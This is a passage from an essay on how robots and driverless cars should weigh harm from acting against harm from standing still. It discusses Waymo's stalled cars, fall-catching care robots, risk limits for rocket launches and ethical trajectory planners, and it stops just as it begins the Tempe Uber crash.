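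The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) describes how stopped Waymo cars affected emergency services and public transport in *Reply Comments* (2026). One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a car out of the way of other crews, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

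SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, against six on the previous Saturday, but it acknowledges that staff were too busy to record everything and that nobody can fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It doesn't trace any injury to the delays. Some later accounts are also wrong about the scale. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and there were only 829 cars. SFCTA also reported at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand.

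Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). This seems only half right. Waymo did have too few people answering, but the cars' designers had also decided that a car without an answer should wait in the road.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, criticises that second decision in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The industry calls the stopped state that a driverless car falls back on a "minimal risk condition", and Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that not just any stop counts. Walker Smith thinks a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't stop arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a human must be ready to take over, and not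 at level 4, where the system needs no such backup. Walker Smith also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, so answering their requests in the order they came in might not have cleared the road.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, so that they ask less often. Both changes make the car's estimate of the harm caused by asking more accurate. They deal with power cuts, but the city is more worried about the next earthquake, when the phone network may also fail and leave requests unanswered.

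### Robots that fall over when switched off

Cutting the power is a reliable last resort for most machines. But a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

Existing safety standards leave a gap, according to BSI, the British standards body, which has published a proposal for a new one. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving about, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Novanta, a components maker involved in the drafting, says work on a standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028.

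By June 2026 the draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, had reached the committee stage, at which national members comment on it. According to ISO, the draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid robot in a care home. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

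Suppose the care robot has legs and has needlessly grabbed a resident, a harm of 3, and a nurse hits the emergency stop. If there is a one in five chance that the robot topples onto the resident, and that is as bad as a fall (a harm of 30), pressing the button adds an expected harm of 0.2 × 30 = 6, twice the harm of the grab. It would be better for the robot to let go, step back and sit down before the power goes off. But a controlled sit-down takes time and electricity, and it relies on the controller, which may be what has failed.

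### Giving inaction a score

Alan Winfield's rescuing robot of 2014 was an early attempt to make a robot's program account for the harm of standing still. In Winfield's account on Robohub, a robot and a human are heading for the same hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right. Standing still and turning left are safe for the robot, so an ordinary collision-avoidance program would choose one of them. Turning right would probably cause a collision with the human, but it might keep them out of the hole.

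Winfield called the simulation that compares these options a consequence engine. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives the scores that the original design suggested for each person or robot: 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the simulation predicts that the human will fall, standing still scores 10 and colliding scores 4, so the robot collides. The scores can also be weighted by probability. If a collision is certain to happen and to prevent the fall, the robot should then collide when the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent.

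In Winfield's 33 runs with two stand-ins for humans, the robot sometimes dithered between them and made only 22 of a possible 66 rescues. A robot that headed for one stand-in and ignored the other would presumably have made at least 33. Dennis and colleagues explain that the robot rated each action by adding up weighted scores for its distance from its goal, the danger to itself, the danger to the humans and its distance from them, and took the action with the highest total. When two people are in equal danger, the totals for rescuing each are nearly equal, so a slight movement is probably enough to change which is higher. The resulting dithering, which nobody had chosen, had much the same effect as standing still.

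Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the consequence engine as a program in a small grid world, where they could check every possible run. They proved that whenever the robot detected a human in danger and had a clear path, the human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person.

A consequence engine can do this only if it can propose actions. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that early designs often gave the robot an ethical layer that could only veto actions suggested by its other software. Such a layer cannot make the robot help if the other software has no plan to help, and if it vetoes every suggestion, the robot does nothing. Their own layer makes plans itself when inaction could cause harm.

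Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, put probabilities into the calculation. They simulated a robot vacuum cleaner working in two rooms, with a human who wanders between them. The robot has four norms, each with a weight that it pays for every time step in which it breaks the norm:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
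| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but not harm people, and it dries up in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, since each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits.

The next scenario has broken glass, which damages the robot if it vacuums it and injures the human whenever they come in. The human has a 12.5 per cent chance of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step therefore carries an expected harm of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while the figure for vacuuming is still 200. The robot cleans up the glass and takes the damage, although doing nothing was the best choice with the puddle. It needs no special rule about inaction to distinguish the two cases.

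In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. It takes one step to reach them, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they will still be talking, so the expected harm from interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass on the floor for ever. The permanently dirty room adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96, which is less than 200.

Most people would rather the robot vacuumed. The result depends on the discount for future steps, which Kasenberg and Scheutz admit is debatable. If each step counted for only half a per cent less than the one before, the penalty would be 200 for the dirty room and about 4 more for the warning, and the robot would vacuum. The result also depends on the simulated human never forgetting the warning. Their method assumes that the robot knows all the probabilities, and the computation grows exponentially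 with the number of norms, so it is more a demonstration of the idea than a design for a real robot.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the same weight to injuring people and allowing them to be injured. Many moral philosophers would object that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, a view that is especially common in medicine. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although five deaths are worse than one. On this view, the care robot should not grab four people who were in no danger to protect a fifth who was in danger.

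There are decent reasons to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. People have a strong claim to be left alone and a weaker one to be rescued by whoever is nearby. An agent can also, at least in principle, avoid harming anybody, but it could never finish preventing all the harm in the world, which was Weld and Etzioni's worry about vigilant machines. A resident who breaks a hip, though, is hurt about as badly whether the robot knocked them over or let them fall.

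The distinction may still apply to robots, even though the designer decides in advance both when the robot catches and when it stands still, and both decisions are equally deliberate. A hospital that decides not to offer a certain treatment also does so deliberately, but hardly anyone would consider it as bad as a hospital that poisons its patients.

A robot that has taken on a task can cause harm by not finishing it. Suppose a surgical robot closes a wound with a sponge still inside, and the patient gets an infection. Although the robot only failed to remove something, people would say it caused the infection rather than merely allowed it, because it had started the operation and removing the sponge was part of the job.

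Some ethicists use the phrase "sphere of responsibility" for the harms that a robot's designers should count as caused by it. The sphere depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it hears someone fall. Harm that a competent adult knowingly risks may lie outside the sphere. The delay when the Waymo car held up the ambulance seems to lie well inside it, since the company had put the car on that street.

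The weight given to caused harm has a large effect on the care robot. Suppose each unit of harm from the robot's own grip counts k times. The expected harm is then k(3 − q) for catching and 30q for standing still, so the robot catches when

q > 3k/(30 + k)

This version counts a bruise as a harm the robot caused even when the robot saved the person, which seems too strict. If the rule multiplies only the harm from needless grabs by k, the robot catches the person when q > 3k/(28 + 3k).

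| Weight on caused harm (k) | Catch when q is above, if every grip injury gets the weight | Catch when q is above, if only needless grabs get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 75% | 51.7% |
| 15 | Never | 61.6% |

At q = 0.2, a fairly modest weight is enough to make the robot stand still. The threshold for k is about 2.1 if the weight applies to every grip injury, or 2.3 if it applies only to needless grabs. At a weight of 15 on every grip injury, the robot would let somebody fall even if the fall were certain, because a bruise with a harm of 2 would count as much as a fall with a harm of 30. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it should therefore say how much worse, since a large weight may mean that the robot never catches anybody.

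Now suppose the robot is walking a resident to dinner and has her arm. Keeping her upright is part of the task it has begun, so if it lets her fall, that harm also counts k times. The comparison becomes k(3 − q) against k × 30q. The weight k cancels, and the threshold returns to 3/31, or 9.7 per cent. For a visitor the robot is only passing in the corridor, the weight applies only to the grab, and the threshold stays high. A designer can therefore fully accept the moral objection and still build a robot that readily catches the residents it is escorting.

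Deciding whom the robot is responsible for protecting is difficult. If a care home buys it to prevent falls, it is probably responsible for everyone who lives there. But a manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame could describe the same machine as a delivery robot, and every fall it failed to prevent would then count as harm it had merely allowed. What people rely on the robot to do seems a better guide than how it is described. If a resident has let go of the handrail because the robot always walks beside her, and the robot then stands still, she is worse off than if there had been no robot.

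## How much risk is accepted, and who bears it

The minimum-expected-harm rule always picks an action, even when every option is dreadful. It finds the option with the least expected harm, but it doesn't determine whether that much harm is acceptable. Someone has to decide that separately, preferably before the robot is put into use.

The care robot's action threshold already contains such a decision, though its designer may not have noticed. The robot catches when q is above 3/31, or about 9.7 per cent. When q is just above that, about nine in ten of the people it grabs were not falling, so the designer has accepted up to 28/3, or about 9.3, needless grabs for each fall the robot prevents. When q is just below the threshold, the robot stands still even though nearly one person in ten is falling.

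Most of the robot's choices are clearer than this. In the Bayes' rule example, 40 of the 1,000 moments were the start of a fall and 180 included a lurch. The robot catches whenever it detects a lurch, so it catches 36 people who are falling, grabs 144 who are not, and misses 4 falls that began without a lurch. The total harm is 36 × 2 + 144 × 3 + 4 × 30 = 624 units, compared with 1,200 if it never caught anyone.

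This robot can do no better with its camera and arms, but the manager of a care home could still reasonably refuse to have it. Those 144 grabs and 4 falls are the accepted risk, which is the harm that remains when the robot follows the rule and that someone has decided to tolerate. If the manager finds that risk intolerable, the robot itself has to change, because its other choices are worse. For example, a gripper that did half as much harm in a needless grab would reduce the total to 408.

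### Small risks in a large fleet

Suppose a manufacturer reduces the risk of injury to one in a million per task. It has 1,000 robots in service, and each does 100 tasks a day. That makes 36.5 million tasks a year and about 36 expected injuries, or about one every ten days.

In a care home with one robot, an injury would happen about once every 27 years on average, so staff could never tell from experience whether the risk was one in a million or one in five million. Only someone who collects reports from the whole fleet could find out. A resident whom the robot helps ten times a day has about a 1 in 274 chance of injury each year.

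A limit on each task therefore can't control the total number of injuries, just as the marksman's two shots were each permitted but forbidden as a pair. But the total is a poor guide by itself, because it grows with the number of robots, and so does the good they do. If the manufacturer doubles the fleet, injuries double to 73 a year, and the number of falls the robots prevent doubles too. A regulator who capped yearly injuries would therefore limit how many of these useful robots could operate.

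Expected values predict outcomes more reliably when there are many events. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With so many accidents, random variation mostly cancels out, so choosing the lower expected number almost certainly means fewer actual deaths. The argument fails for a one-off choice between a 0.001 probability of killing 50 people and a 0.1 probability of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody can know in advance that it will kill fewer people.

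A fleet of robots is usually more like the seat belts. If the injuries are independent, the manufacturer should expect about 25 to 49 in most years. But robots of the same model run the same software, so the injuries may not be independent. A faulty update could cause every robot to make the same mistake at once and injure hundreds of people in one afternoon.

### Ceilings for rocket launches

The simplest way to decide what is tolerable is to set a fixed ceiling. The United States does this for rockets, with figures that anyone can look up in the government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*. An operator may launch only if the risks are within these limits:

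| People at risk | Expected casualties per launch, all together | Probability of becoming a casualty per launch, for each person |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The limit on expected casualties for the public leaves out people in aircraft, whom a separate limit protects.

A launch must meet the limits in both columns, one on each person's risk and the other on expected casualties. Suppose a rocket passes over a million people and exposes each of them to a risk of one in a billion. Each person's risk is far below the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective limit, so the rocket may not launch. Now suppose that the only person at risk is a farmer with a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hit. The expected number of casualties is well below the collective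 limit, but the farmer's risk is five times the individual limit, so the rocket still may not launch. An individual limit alone gives strange results when many people are at risk, as in Huemer's example of the soldier who may destroy a city. Adding a collective limit removes most of these results.

A third requirement deals with disasters that are too improbable to breach a limit on expected casualties. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 50 people adds only 0.00005 to the expected casualties, half of what the collective limit allows. So the eCFR also requires operators to guard against failures that would be very harmful if they happened. Operators can do this by having a way to abort the flight, by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties once it had occurred, or by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough. Those who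 rely on aborting must also design their limits so that they don't abort when that would put the public at more risk than flying on, which means the null action gets no special treatment.

These ceilings apply to each launch, so the total permitted risk grows with the number of launches, just as it does with the number of tasks a robot performs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*, the US had 217 commercial launches in 2025, and the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected number of public casualties would rise from about 0.02 a year to 1. Real launches presumably stay well below the ceiling, but the permitted yearly risk could still rise this much without anybody deciding that it should. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports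 that the Federal Aviation Administration plans a broader overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027, which would be a good time to consider adding a yearly limit.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applied the one-in-a-million limit to each hazard separately, so someone exposed to debris, toxic gas and blast could in principle have faced three times that risk from one launch. The current rule applies the limit to the combined risk from all three hazards.

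### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit on risk gives operators no reason to improve further once they meet it. Much of British safety law instead requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call this approach ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Suppose avoiding one injury is worth £20,000 and "grossly more" means more than three times as much, so the manufacturer must adopt any measure that costs up to £60,000 per injury avoided. (All figures in this example are invented.) In the fleet with 36.5 expected injuries a year, padding the arms costs £500 a year per robot, or £500,000 in total, and halves the injuries. That is about £27,000 for each of the roughly 18 injuries avoided, so the manufacturer must add the padding. An extra camera would halve the remaining injuries, but at £2,000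 a year per robot it would cost about £219,000 per injury avoided, so the manufacturer may leave it off.

The fleet then injures about 18 people a year, and its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). That may not reassure the residents, because ALARP measures whether the manufacturer has tried hard enough, and a machine that is inherently dangerous and expensive to improve can pass. ALARP therefore works best alongside a maximum risk that no machine may exceed, whatever the cost of meeting it. It also requires putting a price on an injury, which the minimum-expected-harm rule avoids by comparing harms only with other harms.

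### Doing better than people

Most people judge driverless cars by comparing them with human drivers. If the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers would, it seems perverse to ban them for hurting some.

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its cars had about 180, whoever was at fault, or 82 per cent fewer. They had 3 crashes involving a death or serious injury, 95 per cent fewer than the estimate of about 58 for human drivers.

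A company has an interest in favourable figures, but independent researchers found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its report *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 per cent fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one.

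Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises two doubts about the comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to be less severe. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Whether including them is unfair depends on who would otherwise have been driving. A robotaxi taking someone home from a bar may well replace a drunk driver, but one taking someone to the airport probably replaces a sober taxi driver.

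Whether robotaxis appear more dangerous than human drivers can also depend on which crashes are counted. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, even though every car had a safety monitor on board. That is one crash per 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. But companies have to report minor bumps that a human driver would never report. IIHS judged only 22 per cent of the driverless-car crashes in its data serious enough for a typical person to report. If that share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 4 per million miles, close to the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the reporting threshold for minor damage rose in 2025. Nine crashes are too few to settle the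 comparison, and they don't show that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers.

For the care robot, the result depends on which human the manager compares it with. In the 1,000 moments above, the robot caused or allowed 624 units of harm. Suppose an attentive carer walking beside the residents would catch 30 of the 40 falls and make 20 needless grabs, with a grip no gentler than the robot's. The carer's total is 30 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 10 × 30 = 420, so the robot fails the test. But if the home is short of staff and nobody would usually be nearby, the total without the robot is 1,200 and the robot passes. A home that uses the robot to replace its carers should use the first comparison, though a manufacturer will prefer the second.

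Beating the human average also doesn't mean that everyone is safer. Waymo reports injury reductions of 93 per cent for crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent with cyclists and 82 per cent with motorcyclists, but only 48 per cent where one vehicle runs into the back of another. Injuries fell in all of these categories, but a lower total doesn't guarantee that. If human drivers in a town injured 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and robot cars injured 30 of each, the total would halve but cyclists' injuries would rise by half.

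### The same total, different people

The minimum-expected-harm rule takes no account of who gets hurt. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy effectively picks the 1,000 at random, while the other harms only members of a single poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would feel very differently about the two policies. People are also more troubled by a policy that is certain to harm one particular person than by one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

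The care robot could easily do the first kind of damage. It grabs people when they lurch, and a resident with a movement disorder may lurch all day. Most of the 144 needless grabs would then happen to a few people whose ordinary movements look like falls.

To deal with such cases, Beckers and colleagues propose that the designer list in advance the groups that deserve protection. If the average harm to any listed group exceeds the average for everybody by more than a margin β, the rule adds a penalty α to the sum.

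Suppose a home has 100 residents, ten of whom have a tremor. With one setting, the robot causes 100 units of harm a month, 60 of which fall on those ten. They average 6 units each, compared with 1 across all residents. With a more hesitant setting, the robot misses more falls and causes 120 units, spread evenly. If β is 2, the first setting incurs the penalty, and the robot should use the second whenever α is above 20. The designer has to state openly how much extra harm the home should accept for fairness, which is a considerable merit.

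The penalty is crude, though. Its size is fixed, so once the ten residents' average harm exceeds the margin, the robot could double that harm without increasing the penalty. If every available action harms some listed group too much, they all receive the same penalty and the robot again compares them only by total harm. The penalty also doesn't protect a group that nobody thought to list. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include all small groups, say of up to five people. That would catch most cases of singling people out, but the list would be very long in a big population.

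### Hansson's condition

Hansson objects to adding up harms. In his example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one person on site can repair it. If the repairman goes in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. If the gas is let out instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so minimising expected harm means sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

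This example is hard to accept in full. Releasing the gas is almost certain to kill somebody, since the chance that all 10,000 survive is less than 1 in 20,000. A manager who let ten people die to avoid being unfair to one would struggle to justify it to their families. But ordering the repairman in seems clearly wrong. If he volunteers, most of the unfairness goes away, although the probabilities and harms are the same. This supports Hansson's more general point that probabilities and harms leave out something important. It also matters who imposes a risk, on whom, and whether they agreed.

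Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. For this right to be overridden, the system that exposes a person to risk must leave her better off and give her a fair share of its advantages. She must benefit herself, because requiring only that someone's benefit outweighs the risk would let a factory poison its neighbours to enrich the rest of the country. The benefit can come from the system as a whole, because requiring one from each risk would forbid nearly everything, including a stranger's driving. Letting people trade like for like, each accepting the other's driving in return for being allowed to drive, would still rule out more complicated exchanges. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while using the products of another factory whose neighbours bear the risk. Her share must also be fair, because otherwise a lower class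 could do all the dangerous jobs and be only slightly better off than with no society at all.

The launch limits can be read this way. They allow staff at neighbouring operations to face ten times the individual risk allowed for a member of the public, and those staff plausibly benefit more from a busy launch site than a farmer under the flight path does.

In the care home, most residents pass the test, because the robot that might grab them needlessly might also save them from a broken hip. Residents with a tremor are a harder case. If they also fall more often than others, they may get the most benefit as well as the most grabs. If they don't, they bear extra risk for other people's safety, and the home owes them something in return, such as a robot that has learned how they usually move. A resident who never leaves her bed gets almost no benefit from a robot that prevents falls, but it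 hardly ever has reason to grab her.

Hansson calls the condition preliminary, and "equitable" needs a much fuller definition. The condition is also no use to a robot with half a second to act. It should be applied earlier, when people decide whether to install the robot and on what terms. They have to justify the risk to each exposed person, and it isn't enough to show that total benefits exceed total harms.

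### A planner that shares out risk

Some engineers have tried to build fairness into the split-second calculation. The best-known attempt is a planner for driverless cars by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; journal version 2023). They worried that carmakers would build cars that protect their passengers however much harm this does to others, since passengers have an incentive to choose such cars.

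At each step, the planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For every path and every road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on the change in speed that the crash would cause:

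change in speed of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × speed at which A and B meet

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model also uses the angle and area of impact, and treats people inside vehicles differently from pedestrians and cyclists. It excludes age, gender and other personal characteristics by design.

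The planner then applies five principles, one of which is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner can choose a path that exceeds this limit only if there is no valid alternative, so the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. If no valid path remains, the planner compares paths by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. The car therefore always has a permitted option, unlike a robot under an absolute rule.

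The other four principles go into a cost, and the planner prefers the path with the lowest:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between pairs of people + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × discount for responsibility

The first term minimises the overall risk, and the second favours equality. The third protects whoever could be worst off, regardless of how likely that is. Because harm is between 0 and 1, a large γ keeps remote disasters from dominating. The last term gives less weight, but never zero, to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

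The equality term can lead the car to choose a path with a higher average risk because the risk is shared more evenly. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, and another gives each of them 0.035. The average risk is 0.03 on the first path and 0.035 on the second. With equal weights, and leaving the last two terms aside, the first path's total is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 and the second's is 0.035 + 0 = 0.035. The car therefore takes the second path, which exposes the passenger to more risk and the cyclist to less than the first path would.

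But if the second path instead gave both people a risk of 0.05, its score would be 0.05, still below 0.07, and the car would take it. The cyclist would be no safer, and the passenger would be in five times as much danger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem arises whenever w₂ is more than half of w₁, however many people are involved, because raising the lowest risk then lowers the weighted inequality term by more than it raises the weighted average. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but only as an example, and left the real values to public debate. Whoever sets them should probably keep w₂ below half of w₁.

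The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was about the same. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because they get hurt more in any collision. In the crashes that occurred in the simulations, however, harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare.

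Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. This principle is also the most questionable of the five. They acknowledge that a car can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or running for her life.

Two ethicists, Kirchmair and Paulo, soon responded in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to later researchers, the two objected that the planner took some of its principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. The levelling-down case supports the second objection, because there the equality term works against the average-risk term and helps nobody.

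*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view, and presents a successor. When a car moves out of a lorry driver's blind spot, its planner may have an exact path, but the driver doesn't know where the car is going. The new planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do next. It can minimise the risk estimated from the car's perspective, the risk estimated from the other people's perspective, or the average of the two.

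In 683 simulated scenarios, averaging worked best. The car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than when it considered only its own view, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Pure altruism did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer. The averaging car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a wider one.

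These percentages do not measure reductions in injuries. The risk as others see it includes their uncertainty, which Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand at low, moderate or high because almost no good models of it exist yet. The other vehicles again did not react to the car. The work shows that, at least in simulation, a car can accept a little more risk to itself and reduce the risk to others by more, but how much people on a real road would gain is unknown.

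### Punishing people for being careful

A familiar objection to cars that minimise harm is that they can make a person's safety precautions a reason to hit them. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and a crash would do 40 units of harm to the one with a helmet and 100 to the one without. A car that only minimises harm would steer into the rider with the helmet.

Aiming for the rider with a helmet might not even reduce harm in the long run. Suppose one motorcycle crash in 1,000 involves a choice between a rider with a helmet and one without, and aiming for the helmet saves 60 units of harm per 1,000 crashes. If riders learn of this and one more in 1,000 stops wearing a helmet, the added harm is also 60 units, which cancels the saving. A designer who minimises expected harm over all crashes would count this effect, which a crash-by-crash calculation leaves out, and would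 therefore have the car ignore helmets.

Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model has no input for helmets, so their planner wouldn't distinguish a rider with a helmet from one without. It would still distinguish a cyclist from someone in a car, and tend to steer towards the car. That preference is easier to defend than one based on helmets, because a helmet puts nobody else at risk, whereas a heavy car protects its occupants partly by making crashes worse for everybody else. The planner's responsibility term gives motorised road users slightly less weight for that reason.

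The care robot can seem to do the same thing. A resident who wears padded hip protectors might suffer only 10 units of harm from a fall, so the robot's threshold for catching her rises to 27.3 per cent, as it did on the padded floor. At q = 0.2, it catches her neighbour but not her. Her expected harm is 2 if the robot stands still and 2.8 if it catches her, so the robot spares her a grab that would probably do her more harm than good, and nobody else gains at her expense. The same unfairness arises only if she and her neighbour start to fall at the same moment and the robot can reach just one of them. It would then catch the neighbour, whereas a home that encourages residents to wear hip protectors might prefer it to catch whoever is closer.

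## Estimating harm from imperfect sensors

The care robot's calculations have so far started from a known q and a known table of harms. A working robot has to estimate both from camera images, laser measurements and the positions of its own joints. It usually does this in five steps:

1. detection: is anything there?
2. classification: what is it?
3. prediction: where will it go next?
4. contact: if the robot carries out a given action, how likely is a collision?
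5. severity: how badly would the collision injure someone?

Suppose the care robot is carrying a tray down a corridor, and its camera detects a shape in a doorway. The shape has a 0.9 probability of being a person. A person standing there has a 0.3 probability of stepping out, and if she does, the robot has a 0.5 probability of failing to stop in time. If a collision would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm of continuing is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.35 units.

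Errors multiply along this chain. If each of the three probabilities is a third too low, the estimate comes out at 0.4, less than a third of the correct figure. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a designer shouldn't rely on this, because one dim light bulb can make several steps less accurate at once.

A worse mistake is to pass on only the most likely answer at each step. The shape is probably a person, and a person would probably stay in the doorway, so the software predicts no collision and calculates the expected harm as zero instead of 1.35 units.

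### How badly a collision would hurt

The driverless-car planner by Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm mainly from the change in speed that a crash would cause. For a robot arm, a common starting point is the energy that the collision can put into the body:

energy = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (mass of arm × mass of body part) / (mass of arm + mass of body part)

Here v is the speed at which they meet. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, but doubling the mass of the arm may hardly change it. If a 4 kg arm hits a free 0.6 kg hand, μ is 0.52 kg. With an 8 kg arm it is 0.56 kg, only 7 per cent more, because the light hand gets pushed away.

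A hand that can't move away is in much more danger. At half a metre per second, the 4 kg arm transfers about 0.065 joules to a free hand. If the hand is against a table, it absorbs nearly all of the arm's 0.5 joules, almost eight times as much.

The peak force also depends on the body part that is hit. If the designer treats the point of contact as a spring with stiffness k, the peak force is v × √(μk). A forehead that is 15 times as stiff as a belly would receive nearly four times the force at the same speed and masses. The robot's shape matters too, since a corner with a tenth of the contact area produces ten times the pressure at the same force.

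To estimate harm from force, the designer needs a curve that gives the probability of injury at each level of force. The curve is usually S-shaped, close to 0 for a light touch and close to 1 for a violent blow, and it differs between body parts. The designer then multiplies that probability by the severity of the injury to get the expected harm for the table.

The data for these curves are plentiful for car crashes but thin for robots in homes. Police and hospitals record huge numbers of road injuries, while care robots have injured very few people so far. Researchers can press a probe against a volunteer's arm until it starts to hurt, but they can't continue until a bone breaks. They would also hesitate to recruit frail 85-year-olds, even though these are the people a care robot is most likely to be holding.

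Frailty also makes the typical injury a poor estimate of expected harm. Suppose a fall does 10 units of harm to nine residents in ten and 210 units to the tenth, who breaks a hip. The average is 30, as in the care robot's table. A designer who entered the typical figure of 10 would raise the action threshold from 9.7 to 27.3 per cent. Using the average avoids this error, but the robot would do better still if it recognised the frail resident, whose own threshold is only about 1.4 per cent.

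### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had estimated at each moment:

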